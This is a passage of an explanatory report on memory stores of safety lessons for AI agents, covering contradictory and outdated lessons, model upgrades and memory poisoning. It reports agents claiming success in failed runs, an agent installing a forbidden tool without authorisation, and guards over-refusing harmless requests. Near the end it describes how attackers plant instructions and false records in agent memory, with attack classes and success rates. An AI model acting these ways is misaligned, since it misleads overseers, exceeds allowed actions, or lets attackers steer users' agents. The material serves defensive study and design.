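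Reducing the number of lessons that compete for retrieval is more effective. MemCollab classifies the task and searches only the matching entries, which works well as long as the program classifies "free up space" as a task that may involve deleting data. Merging duplicates, as LiSA does in its daily rebuild, also frees places, but every merge can lose a condition that mattered. The simplest protection is probably to keep safety lessons in a separate store with their own reserved places, so that lessons about disk quotas can't displace them, however many the agent writes.

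A better search can find a lesson that the system has hidden, but not one it has deleted. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) demonstrates this with a memory that kept only the most recent entries. The agent recalled the fact it needed 22.7% of the time with room for two entries, 46.8% with five and 100% with ten, and a perfect method of choosing among the remaining entries would have made no difference. The older systems deleted cases mainly to keep searches fast. A few thousand sentences take up almost no space on a modern computer, so a company can move rarely used lessons out of the agent's everyday search and still let the guard search all of them before the agent deletes anything or makes a payment.

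## What to do when lessons contradict each other

A guard that searches every stored lesson before a deletion is more likely to find the right one, but it may also find two that contradict each other. Suppose the store contains both "confirm before deleting a table" and "do not ask for confirmation during clean-ups". If an agent cleaning up a database is about to delete a table called "tmp_orders", it will break one of these lessons whether or not it asks first.

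### Why lessons contradict each other

Both lessons may be right but lack a condition. The first came from the deletion that stopped the order page. The second might have come from a nightly job that got stuck waiting for approval to delete its own scratch tables. Specifying in each lesson who created the table resolves the conflict. *SubtleMemory* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, creates contradictions by taking two compatible facts and removing the detail that reconciles them, such as a year, a version or a location. A model that condenses a long episode into one sentence can drop such a detail by accident.

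Some contradictions reflect a real disagreement between people. The owner of the orders data wants to approve every deletion, while the manager who pays for storage wants clean-ups to run without interruption. Both know who created "tmp_orders" and when somebody last used it, so more facts won't help. They disagree about how much risk is acceptable and who gets to decide.

One of the lessons may also be wrong. Perhaps a user said "you don't need to keep asking me" about an old TODO file, and the agent recorded this as a rule for all clean-ups. Somebody should correct or delete that lesson, because adding an exception for clean-ups to the lesson it contradicts would preserve the mistake. A correct lesson can also become wrong when circumstances change. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents follow outdated instructions even when the code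 contradicts them.

The wording of contradictory lessons rarely shows which kind of conflict it is. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, describes a project whose file listed one folder for new components and, a few lines later, a different one. That could be a typing error, separate rules for two kinds of component, or the preferences of two developers. To find out, somebody has to trace the instructions to the people or episodes they came from, which is possible only if the store records each entry's source.

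### How older systems looked for contradictions

For the master's thesis *Design and Evaluation of a Self Cleaning Agent*, Racine (1997) built a program that checked case bases for redundant and inconsistent entries. The cases were mostly free text, such as advice for help-desk staff at a cable television company.

The program finds redundant cases almost automatically. It removes filler words, reduces the rest to their stems, replaces synonyms using an editable thesaurus and picks out key words. If two cases share more than 80% of their key words, it compares them again by trigrams (three-character sequences). It then shows likely duplicates to a person, who decides what to do. In a test, five people typed in 210 cases. The program caught 97 of the 103 redundant cases and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 107.

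Finding inconsistent cases takes more work by hand. A user has to write guidelines, which are sets of words that shouldn't occur together. "Line printer toner cartridge" is one, because line printers don't use toner. The program raises an alert if all the words of a guideline r appear close together in one case. It can also check two cases, c₁ and c₂, that somebody wants to combine:

k(r) ⊆ k(c₁) ∪ k(c₂)

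Here k is the set of key words, so the alert means that the two cases together contain every key word in the guideline. This second check is useful because two entries that are each correct can be dangerous when combined. In Racine's example, three cases recommend morphine, one for a broken arm, one for a broken leg and one for a broken neck. Each dose is correct, but a patient with all three injuries should not get all three doses.

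The thesis measured only the speed of the inconsistency check, which compared a long case with forty guidelines in less than a second. The number of contradictions it would catch depends on whether somebody has written the right guidelines, and a company that hadn't foreseen the conflict over clean-ups wouldn't have a guideline for it.

Free text is also hard to compare because people describe the same fault in different words, and trigrams can give a high score to sentences that look alike but differ in meaning. This is especially likely with contradictions. "Ask before deleting a table" and "never ask before deleting a table" share 25 of the longer sentence's 31 trigrams, or 81%, so they look like near-duplicates. A program that merged them automatically could remove the safety lesson.

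Simple text checks to find contradictions still perform poorly. The one in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* flagged 28 possible conflicts, and a researcher confirmed 16 of them. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a detector that looked for opposing words in collections of conflicting personal memories, and it found only 18% of the conflicts. Language models that read the whole collection did much better, with average scores above 3 out of 4 for noticing and describing the conflict.

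A practical method would use embeddings to find each lesson's nearest neighbours and a language model to check them for contradictions. A store of 1,000 lessons has 499,500 possible pairs, but comparing each lesson with its ten nearest neighbours takes at most 10,000 comparisons. LiSA's mixed-label rules start from a similar search for neighbouring cases with opposite answers. Searching by similarity would miss lessons that conflict only in certain situations. "Keep the disk below 80% full" doesn't resemble "confirm before deleting a table", but the two conflict when the disk is full and the table's owner is on holiday and can't confirm.

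### Membrane's paired conditions

*Membrane* tries to prevent conflicts caused by missing conditions by storing both sides of a decision in one entry. The guard is designed to stop malicious requests, not an agent's own mistakes, but its format would also suit the deletion lesson:

| Part of the entry | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Conditions for blocking | The agent is about to delete a table it did not create, and the owner has not approved |
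| Evidence required | The database log names another creator, and there is no record of approval |
| Conditions for allowing | The agent created the table during this task |

Real entries also record the attacker's strategy, the requested action and the intended harm. The strategy comes from a fixed list that includes persuasion and role-play, with an "other" category for anything new. Because the program files entries by strategy rather than topic, an entry about persuasion can apply to requests for both weapons and a hateful email.

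The guard learns from pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless but similar. After each pair, a planning model looks at the guard's decisions and the entries it retrieved, and chooses one of four actions:

- Create an entry if none covers this pattern.
- Update an entry that covers the pattern but needs better conditions. After a wrongful refusal, this means widening the conditions for allowing, and after a missed attack, strengthening the conditions for blocking.
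- Delete an entry that misled the guard.
- Skip the update if an existing entry is good enough.

A second model writes the text, and an ordinary program rejects entries that are duplicates, have missing fields or exceed the store's capacity. That program can't check whether the conditions are correct.

When a new request arrives, a search finds similar entries, a model called the critic discards those that don't apply, and the guard decides. In entries for agents, if the request clearly matches one particular condition for allowing, the guard is instructed to allow it even if it otherwise looks dangerous. This is a sensible way to limit over-refusal, but it makes a mistake in that condition more serious than a mistake elsewhere.

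### How well the pairs worked

The researchers tested the guard on HarmBench, which contains harmful requests to chat models, and on AgentHarm. They disguised the requests with six methods of attack. The main comparisons were with other guards that use a memory: RAD on HarmBench, and GuardAgent and AGrail on AgentHarm. These are averages over the six attacks for HarmBench, and over the six attacks and the undisguised requests for AgentHarm:

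| Benchmark | Guard | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | None | 86.6% | 1.3% |
| HarmBench | RAD | 36.0% | 3.4% |
| HarmBench | *Membrane* | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| AgentHarm | None | 95.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentHarm | GuardAgent | 19.1% | 52.5% |
| AgentHarm | AGrail | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| AgentHarm | *Membrane* | 27.6% | 9.4% |

On AgentHarm, GuardAgent let fewer harmful requests through, but it refused more than half of the harmless ones, which few companies would accept. The paired memory gave a much better balance, but it still let through 53.2% of harmful requests that used persuasion, so it wouldn't be enough as an agent's only protection.

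Removing parts of the system shows where the balance came from. These are the results on AgentHarm, from separate runs with slightly different averages:

| Version | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 25.9% | 6.3% |
| Without the paired conditions | 19.4% | 20.5% |
| Without learning from pairs | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Without the critic | 28.9% | 8.8% |
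| Without details of the agent's tools and actions | 20.1% | 17.1% |

Learning from pairs of harmful and harmless examples mattered most. In another test, the researchers added the parts one at a time. Giving entries a place for both kinds of condition slightly raised the refusal rate for harmless requests, from 27.3% to 29.3%. The rate fell to 13.2% only when the guard also learned from harmless examples. An accident usually supplies only the harmful example, so a company that wanted paired deletion lessons would have to collect examples of harmless deletions too.

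The low refusal rate may also depend on the model. The main tests used Qwen3-8B. In repeat tests with the larger Qwen3-32B, the system refused 35–48% of harmless AgentHarm requests, depending on the attack.

The paper also compares the memory with training by fine-tuning the same guard on the interactions that the memory learned from. On HarmBench attacks that were new to both, the memory scored 90.9 and the fine-tuned guard 88.9 on a combined measure of blocking attacks and allowing harmless requests. The fine-tuned guard let through 0.9% of attacks, compared with 12.7% for the memory, but it refused 17.5–20.4% of harmless requests, compared with the memory's 3.6–5.4%. The memory had the advantage of learning during the test, and when the researchers froze it, it scored 84.8, below the fine-tuned guard. So here, too, much of the case for written lessons depends on being able to keep updating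 them.

None of this shows that paired conditions can settle a disagreement between people. The guard learns from requests that someone has already labelled harmful or harmless, but the data owner and the storage manager disagree about that label. If both complained, the planner would probably keep tightening and loosening the same entry.

### Rules for choosing between two lessons

When a conflict is still in the store, the agent or guard needs some way to choose. Each of the obvious rules can fail:

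| Rule | Case in which it gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The more specific lesson wins | After an accident, the company requires approval for all deletions. An old lesson about not asking during Friday clean-ups is more specific, so the agent still doesn't ask. |
| The newer lesson wins | The newest lesson comes from an impatient remark about one TODO file. |
| The more authoritative source wins | The head of IT has said that test databases need no approval. A junior analyst has noted that this one contains real customer orders. |
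| The safer action wins | The agent waits all night for approval to delete old logs. The disk fills up and the order page stops. |
| A person decides | The only person on duty at 3 a.m. doesn't know what the table is for and approves the deletion. |

The first rule often gives no answer. "Confirm before deleting a table" applies to table deletions in any job, while "do not ask for confirmation during clean-ups" applies to every action in a clean-up. Neither lesson covers every situation the other does, so neither is more specific.

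Yang and colleagues tested several fixed rules on 541 conflicts in personal memories, built so that the available facts didn't determine one right answer. Choosing the newest memory fails when somebody keeps switching between two habits, because the latest switch may not last. Following the majority was also fragile, because votes were often close. When a missing context caused the conflict, the vote was tied 28% of the time, and the margin was one memory or less 71.5% of the time.

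They then had models first identify what was unresolved and choose one of six responses: commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a reversible trial. This made all three models' confidence fit the evidence better, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score hardly changed. The scoring rewarded the kind of caution that the method encourages, so the improvement is only moderate evidence that people would be better off.

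A reversible trial would work well for "tmp_orders". The agent could rename the table, wait a week and delete it if nothing breaks. The manager gets a clean-up without interruptions and the owner can still recover the data. If the agent has no reversible option, the safer action is probably the best default for deletions, since a company can usually recover from a late clean-up more easily than from a lost table.

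### What models do with contradictory instructions

A rule for resolving conflicts is useful only if the model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions about, for example, which tool to call or where to save a file. They kept the wording fixed and changed how the instructions reached the model.

When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first one 72–95% of the time, counting only replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23–63% of the time. This difference is worrying for lesson stores, because many systems put all the retrieved lessons in one block. If the lesson about clean-ups scores 0.74 in the search and the deletion lesson 0.73, the clean-up lesson may come first, and the model may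 follow it for that reason alone.

A permanent safety rule won't necessarily override a lesson that contradicts it. Qwen 3 models followed the operator's instruction, placed first in the system message, in only 6–17% of its conflicts with later instructions, and Qwen 3.5 models followed it in 12–42%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed it in 63% and 76%. The instructions were mostly single lines about ordinary software tasks, so the rates for real safety lessons could be quite different.

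Numbering the instructions by priority helped. With reasoning turned on, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the stated priority in 95% of the replies that chose one of the instructions, up from 76%. But when Laddha and colleagues also counted replies that followed neither instruction, no model kept even two levels of priority in order 95% of the time.

Two smaller examples also suggest that models don't apply sensible rules for resolving contradictions by themselves. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that kept timing out in four test cases because its prompt told it to read a file when it had no tools. Adding a newer instruction below the old one fixed two cases. Moving the new instruction to the top and stating that it took priority fixed all four. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent had a general instruction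 to be resourceful and a specific one not to install a certain tool. The agent went ahead with the installation without waiting for authorisation, although the specific instruction should have taken priority.

Models also rarely mention that they have ignored an instruction. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that Laddha and colleagues examined flagged the conflict or hedged. The models that Yang and colleagues tested were much better at pointing out conflicts, perhaps because they were giving advice rather than carrying out a task, but they were still weak at asking the question that would have resolved the conflict.

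An agent can't notice a conflict if it sees only one side. Yang and colleagues also tested four memory systems that extracted memories from long conversations. The best, Letta, preserved the whole conflict 91.7% of the time, and the worst, MemOS, 46.2%. The others often kept facts about the right topic but lost the context, the date or the source.

Retrieving both conflicting lessons isn't enough either. In *MemSyco-Bench*, agents using the memory system Mem0 were right 70% of the time when the search returned only the correct evidence, but 36% of the time when it also returned a conflicting memory. The two groups contained different questions, so the conflicting memory may not explain the whole difference. In tests where an old memory conflicted with an updated one, asking the agent "Are you sure?" made its answers worse.

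Agents can also struggle to recover from an error in a single entry. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents plausible but wrong advice for their current task. All five models followed it at the first step 63–72% of the time. On tasks where Qwen3.5-27B followed the advice, its success rate fell from 49.0% without memory to 23.5%. On another benchmark, a warning to verify before acting reduced the damage from wrong advice by 17.2 percentage points for the same model, but also reduced the benefit of good advice by 11.0 points.

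The agent did better when it first tried without memory and received advice only after a failure, which would be too late to prevent a dangerous deletion.

These results suggest that companies should resolve as many conflicts as they can before lessons reach the model. A permission system should then enforce those decisions for dangerous actions.

### When somebody has to decide

A company could find out how many conflicts paired conditions would resolve by collecting contradictory lessons from its own store. For each conflict, it would write a set of realistic cases with all the relevant facts and ask the people responsible for the two lessons what the agent should do. Some conflicts would disappear because both people gave the same answers. In others, one person would admit that their lesson was wrong, and the rest would be real disagreements.

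Suppose two people still disagree in a share d of the cases. Any single answer can match only one of them in those cases, so the agent's average agreement with the two can be at most

1 − d/2

If two people writing a company's lessons disagree in 10% of cases, an agent's average agreement with them can't exceed 95%, because it can match only one of them in each disputed case. If the company then tests an agent that uses paired conditions and finds average agreement of 80%, better conditions, better retrieval or closer adherence to the lessons could add up to 15 percentage points. Better lessons can't add the remaining five until the company decides whose answer counts.

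If d were close to zero in most companies, paired conditions would be enough in principle, and researchers could concentrate on writing them well. That seems unlikely for deletions, payments and privacy, where departments often have different interests. A manager with authority over both departments could give the data owner the final say on tables less than a year old and the storage manager the final say on everything older. An entry with paired conditions could easily record that decision, but the agent shouldn't make it by choosing whichever lesson comes first in its prompt.

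## How lessons go out of date

A decision about who approves deletions can be right when a manager makes it and wrong six months later, because the company has changed and the stored text hasn't. The deletion lesson depends on at least five things that can change:

| What changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tools | A new database keeps deleted tables for thirty days | The agent keeps asking about deletions that anyone could undo |
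| The rules | The storage manager now decides about old tables | The agent asks the wrong person |
| The tasks | The agent now cleans up storage buckets | A search for advice on buckets rarely finds the lesson |
| The threats | Attackers learn to forge the owner's approval | The agent asks and gets a false yes |
| The model | A new model takes "owner" to mean the account that created the table | The agent waits for a reply from a script |

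An outdated lesson that adds caution mostly wastes time, but one that removes caution can cause an accident. Suppose an agent notes that it can delete tables without asking because they are recoverable for thirty days. If the company later cuts that period to one day, following the old note becomes dangerous.

### Tools that change without notice

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a tool changes silently. They built small calendar, task-list and mail services in two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. An agent completed a task on one version, then got a similar task on the same version or the other one. In one case, the calendar's "attendees" field had been renamed "guests". The agent saw the new name in the tool's definition but still filled in "attendees". The calendar accepted the request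 and stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that the event was scheduled.

When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with current experience and 23% with outdated experience. Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 26–49% of the time, and they reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. At most 6% of agents with experience searched the documentation before acting. Success fell further as agents gained more outdated experience.

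Outdated experience lowered the agent's success rate by 20–30 percentage points when the agent kept it in notes or skills, compared with 53 points when it stayed in the full conversation history. Adding version numbers and a notice that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling the agent to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised it to 91%, but took more than twice as many model calls.

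An agent can check a calendar entry by reading it back, but reading back after a deletion only confirms that the table is gone. If an action is irreversible, the agent has to check before acting. An agent that relies on the thirty-day recovery period could test it by deleting and restoring a scratch table before deleting a real one.

These experiments used simple services, and none of the six models was among the strongest available. One model, Qwen3.8-Flash, read back every result without being told to and nearly always recovered, so training can help. The experience was also about using a tool rather than avoiding harm.

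A company could instead have an agent update its stored advice whenever a tool changes. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 105 releases of 57 software projects, each of which made part of a set of written skills wrong. Six agents received the official record of every code change and had to correct the outdated lines without touching the rest. Their F1 scores ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%. GPT-5.4 caught the most outdated lines, 74.6%, but about 44% of the lines it changed were not on the list of outdated ones.

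Newer models would probably do better, but most lesson stores don't have such a complete record of what changed. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that developers rarely track versions for stored tool use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, finds that current systems mostly cannot detect such changes before they cause failures.

### Old and new facts side by side

Adding the correct fact to a memory store doesn't stop a search from returning the old one. In *StaleBench* (2026), a store might hold both a current and an outdated statement about which team a cyclist rides for. Both name the cyclist, so both match a question about the current team almost equally well. Across a set of real facts, similarity search returned the outdated version 53% of the time.

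Requiring retrieved lessons to be more similar to the request is unlikely to help. An outdated lesson is usually as similar to the request as its replacement, so a stricter filter would tend to keep or remove both. It can also remove useful memories. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a different problem, in which chat models used memories where they didn't belong. Raising the minimum similarity from 0 to 0.6 cut failures caused by memories from unrelated domains from 50% to 0%, but it raised failures to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%.

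Often nobody says that the old fact is wrong. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a model has to work this out. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked directly whether the user still cycled, made a request that assumed so, and made a neutral request for a commuting plan. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models they tested:

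| Type of question | The same fact changed | A related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% |
| Neutral request | 71% | 55% |

The model could usually recognise an outdated memory when asked about it, but often went along with a request based on it. For example, a user might say "Clear out the old tables, we can always restore them" after the recovery period has changed.

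Chao and colleagues also built a memory that checks old entries whenever new information arrives. A model finds entries that are related to the new information or directly contradict it, then keeps each one, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But on neutral requests, which are most like an agent's ordinary work, it scored only 32% and 43%. The method is therefore a promising way to record that a lesson has expired, but the results are weaker evidence that an agent will then act correctly.

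### A prohibition that no longer applies

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports the closest test of an obsolete safety lesson. An agent inherited six short memories about a business. One warned against reusing a targeted discount because it had hurt customer retention. A later record withdrew the warning, but the memory still contained it. Before responding to a competitor's price cut, the agent could check the records behind two of the six memories.

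Six models followed the withdrawn warning in 116 of 150 episodes, or 77%. They checked the memory's source 20% of the time when the memory contained the warning, compared with 67% when Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text. When the experiment used one of the two checks on the warning's source, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The models therefore usually followed the correction once they had it, but rarely looked for it themselves.

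Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made little difference. The agent did much better with a general rule to prioritize checking memories that state a limit on an action it is considering. In a version with three warnings, this rule raised the share of decisions that matched the current record by 89 percentage points. A company could easily add such a rule to an agent's prompt, but it would have to keep the source records and make them easy to access.

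The mistake here, being too cautious about a discount, is much less serious than losing customer data. Treating a stored prohibition as settled is even useful while the prohibition still holds. But the permission notes that Liang and colleagues studied show that agents can also follow a note that removes a check.

### When a new model inherits the lessons

Replacing the model changes how the agent reads every lesson at once. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models write notes on 48 invented histories, then tested each model on both sets of notes. These are the shares of questions answered correctly:

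| Model reading the notes | Its own notes | The other model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.2% | 33.9% |

Qwen wrote better notes than Llama, and Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own. If a company upgraded from Llama to Qwen and kept the old notes, Qwen would score 13 percentage points lower than if it wrote new ones. Most of the errors came from facts that the writer had left out, and rewriting the notes in another style wouldn't restore those facts.

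The search can also get worse without any change to the text. When Goyal and Ray upgraded the embedding model and converted every stored entry, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 54.5%. When they converted only half the entries, it reached 47.5%, with no error message. After such an upgrade, a company should convert the whole store and check that requests that used to retrieve the deletion lesson still do.

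Results from agents are more encouraging. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, whether that model was stronger or weaker, though they did best with their own. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), lessons written by GPT-6-Astra more than doubled Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate at controlling robots. But GPT-6-Astra always closed the gripper fully on an object, so it never wrote a lesson about doing so, and the other models didn't pick up the habit.

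That last result matters for safety because an agent that always looks for a backup before deleting a table may never have the accident that would produce a lesson about backups. If its successor lacks the habit, the store will have no lesson to replace it. A company should therefore test a new model on dangers that the old one handled without a lesson, as well as on those the stored lessons cover.

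### Measuring change over time

Leake and Wilson wanted developers to keep measuring their two regularities, and Wilson's doctoral thesis, *The Husbandry of Experience* (2001), describes how to interpret the results:

| Trend | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The most similar cases are less often the most useful | The search ignores a feature that has become important | Add the feature to the search |
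| The most similar cases are less often the most useful | The right solutions have changed | Correct the old solutions |
| Few new problems resemble stored cases, and the share isn't rising | The tasks have changed | Collect more cases |
| Few new problems resemble stored cases, but the share is rising | The system is already learning the new tasks | Let it continue |

Suppose that in January the store has a similar lesson for 95% of an agent's deletions, and the top-ranked lesson gives the right advice for 90% of them. If the figures in June are 95% and 70%, the tasks are still familiar but the advice has become less reliable. Collecting more lessons at random would do little good, so somebody should check whether the database or the rules changed.

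Wilson tested a simple correction on a program that estimated tuition fees for 1,302 colleges. The program added up its percentage errors over time, so that random errors would mostly cancel out. If the total stayed above a threshold, it fitted a line to the errors and used this to adjust old prices as it retrieved them. In a typical simulation of fifteen years with 2% annual inflation, the average errors were:

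| Method | Random colleges | Similar colleges |
|---|---|---|
| No updating | 18% | 18% |
| Adding new cases | 17% | 13% |
| Correcting for the trend | 14% | 14% |
| Both | 14% | 12% |

When the requests covered all kinds of colleges, correcting the old cases helped more than adding new ones. The method also keeps the original prices in the store, so a user can easily undo a bad correction. But prices rise gradually, whereas a database's recovery period changes on a single day, and one wrong deletion may cause damage before any trend appears.

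Measuring whether old cases have become less useful is also harder than measuring whether the tasks have changed, because someone has to know the right answer. Anyone can look up a college's published fees, but a company may never find out what would have happened if its agent hadn't asked.

### Spam filters and opponents that adapt

Spam filtering is a better comparison for changing threats, because spammers deliberately alter their messages to get past the filter. In *A Case-Based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering*, Delany, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) used a store of labelled emails to handle concept drift, which is change over time in the pattern a program has learned. Delany and Bridge describe the filter, ECUE, which finds the stored emails most similar to a new one and blocks the new one only if all of them are spam. This cautious rule protects legitimate messages,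 much as a guard could allow a deletion only if every similar case was safe.

The researchers updated the filter by adding new emails as cases and by periodically reselecting which features of the text to compare. The journal version (2005) reports that both kinds of update helped the filter keep up with changes in spam. The second kind is easy to neglect in a lesson store. If attackers start forging approvals, a new lesson about forgery will help only if the search can tell a verified approval from an unverified one.

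The comparison is fair because attackers who target an agent also learn from their failures. But spam filters get far more feedback. People see the spam that gets through and can label it within seconds, and they can check the spam folder for messages blocked by mistake. A company has few accidents to learn from, and when an agent avoids a deletion, there is nothing comparable to inspect.

### Lessons that remove their own evidence

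A safety lesson that works also removes the evidence that the company still needs it. Suppose an agent carries out N clean-ups. Without the lesson, each would cause an accident with probability h, and the lesson prevents a share e of those accidents. The expected number of accidents is

N × h × (1 − e)

If a lesson prevents every accident, there will be no accidents whether the danger is still common or disappeared a year ago. Even if the lesson is imperfect, a lack of accidents is weak evidence that it is obsolete. If one in 1,000 clean-ups would cause an accident without the lesson, and the lesson prevents 90% of those accidents, there is about a 90% chance of seeing none in 1,000 clean-ups. Someone who initially thought the lesson was as likely as not to be obsolete should, after seeing none, raise that estimate only from 50% to about 52.5%.

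Removing the lesson and waiting isn't a good test either. If each clean-up still has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident and the agent does 200 a month, there is an 82% chance that the first month will pass without one. The company could easily conclude that the lesson was useless.

The deletion lesson produces some evidence of whether it helps, because owners answer the agent's questions. Each time an owner replies "no, we still use that table", the lesson may have prevented an accident. A lesson that makes the agent silently skip a table gives no such feedback. This is a good reason to write safety lessons as checks with a recorded result wherever possible.

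A long run of approvals still doesn't prove that the lesson is obsolete. If each request takes two minutes of an owner's time and an accident takes ten hours to fix, asking is worthwhile if it prevents more than one accident in 300 requests. The company would need about 900 approvals in a row to be 95% confident that refusals are rarer than that. But if the new database can restore a table in six minutes, asking is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one bad deletion in three requests, and eight approvals in a row would be enough. Finding out how much harm a mistake would now cause can therefore settle the question much faster than counting approvals, provided that owners read the requests before approving them.

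### Expiry dates, retesting and rebuilding

Expiry dates suit permissions better than prohibitions. If "don't ask during clean-ups" expires after a month, the worst result is usually an unnecessary question, but if the deletion lesson expires, the agent may delete a live table. For lessons that add caution, the date should prompt a review, and the lesson should stay in force until somebody decides.

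The calendar is a crude guide to when a lesson needs review. Wilson studied a year of visits to Indiana University's website and found that students used the pages on academic requirements heavily in autumn and seldom in summer. A lesson about closing the annual accounts could similarly go unused for eleven months and be essential in the twelfth. A change of model, database or company policy is a better reason for a review, although this approach will also miss changes that nobody announces.

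Periodic retesting addresses the missing evidence more directly. A company can repeat its simulated clean-ups on a current copy of the database, with and without the lesson. It can also run a second agent without the lesson alongside the real one, allowing it to propose deletions but not carry them out. If the second agent proposes deleting tables whose owners have just refused permission, the lesson is still useful. If it asks first without being told to, the new model may no longer need the lesson. The company has to keep the copy up to date, because a test on an old copy would only show whether the lesson was right when the copy was made.

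Rebuilding lessons from stored reports, as LiSA does with its policies, is most useful when a company changes models or discovers that a lesson lacks an important detail. In Goyal and Ray's tests, Qwen rebuilt its notes from the full histories and recovered at least 90% of its normal performance in 34 of 48 cases. Neither Qwen nor Llama ever reached that level by rewriting the old notes without the histories. But Llama failed every time even with the full histories, because it ran out of space before finishing. A company should therefore test rebuilding before relying on it. Full records can also contain private information, which may limit how long the company can keep them.

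Rebuilding the lessons from accident reports can also bring back an obsolete one. The original report describes a database without a recovery period, so a model that reads only that report will again write "confirm with the owner before deleting a table". The company therefore has to store a record of later changes with the accident reports, including the date deletion became reversible and any date it stopped being reversible.

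## False and poisoned lessons

Rebuilding lessons from stored reports works only if the reports are true, and false entries can get into a lesson store in several ways. An agent may make a mistake, for example by concluding from one successful restore that the company can recover any deleted table. A user may give bad feedback, perhaps by marking a sensible question as a fault because it interrupted their work. Or somebody may plant a false entry, which researchers call memory poisoning.

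The cause of a false lesson affects which decisions go wrong. Unintentional mistakes reflect the model's habits, and bad feedback reflects the users' interests. An attacker can target the decision that does the most harm and change tactics if a check blocks the attack. A defence that works well against scattered mistakes may therefore do little against a planted lesson.

### Why one bad write is worse than one bad prompt

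In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read. An agent without memory loses those instructions with the rest of its context when the task ends, but one with memory may store them and act on them weeks later, without further effort from the attacker.

Suppose the agent stores the text with probability w. On each of N later tasks, it retrieves the stored text with probability r and then acts on it with probability f. The expected number of affected tasks is

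w × N × r × f

If w is 0.5, r is 0.2 and f is 0.3, an agent that carries out 1,000 tasks will act on the text about 30 times. The same instructions in a single prompt could affect only one task. The attack is also harder to trace, because the entry may look like one of the agent's own notes.

### Attempts against real products

Companies have already tried to write to the memories of other people's AI assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies' websites had buttons that offered to summarise a page with an AI assistant but also passed on a hidden request to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. All 31 were real businesses looking for publicity, and Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools designed for the purpose.

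Microsoft counted attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded. Their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported attacks no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot. The count is good evidence that outsiders want to influence what assistants remember, but weaker evidence that they have done much harm. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also cites 2025 incidents involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock. Security researchers reported both, so the incidents are better evidence of weaknesses in the products than of damage to users. Nobody seems to have documented a real attack on a store of safety lessons.

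### How outside text becomes a memory

Dash and colleagues studied what an outsider can do without access to an agent's memory, its instructions or the user's account. They found four routes into memory, which they call write channels:

- The agent reads text that tells it to save something, and it obeys.
- The agent has a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful.
- The agent summarises its work when its context fills up or a session ends, and outside text ends up in the summary.
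- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill.

Nine weaknesses make these routes exploitable. Two are in the model, which can't reliably distinguish instructions from data or keep track of where each piece of text came from. Two are in the prompts, which often give vague rules about what to save and don't require summaries to separate trusted from untrusted sources. The other five are in the surrounding software. For example, most systems don't check an entry before storing it, and a skill that keeps refining itself can build on an unsafe step.

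The paper also describes six classes of attack. Three of them (direct commands, conditional commands and heavy repetition) leave signs that a filter might detect. The other three look like ordinary content: false facts, invented records of past successes, and unsafe steps in a new skill. Invented successes are especially relevant here because many systems write lessons from records of past successes.

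Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model gpt-oss-120b. The last column below multiplies the two published rates for each class of attack and averages the results:

| Agent | Attack stored an entry | Stored entry later affected behaviour | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% |
| HERMES | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

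HERMES saves information more readily and puts its memory in the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it decides to search. The researchers conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are easier to exploit. This is plausible, but the two agents differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. The same risk applies to keeping a core of safety lessons permanently loaded. The agent always sees every lesson in the core, including any that an attacker has added, so a company should let only a few people change it.

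Existing defences against prompt injection helped only partly:

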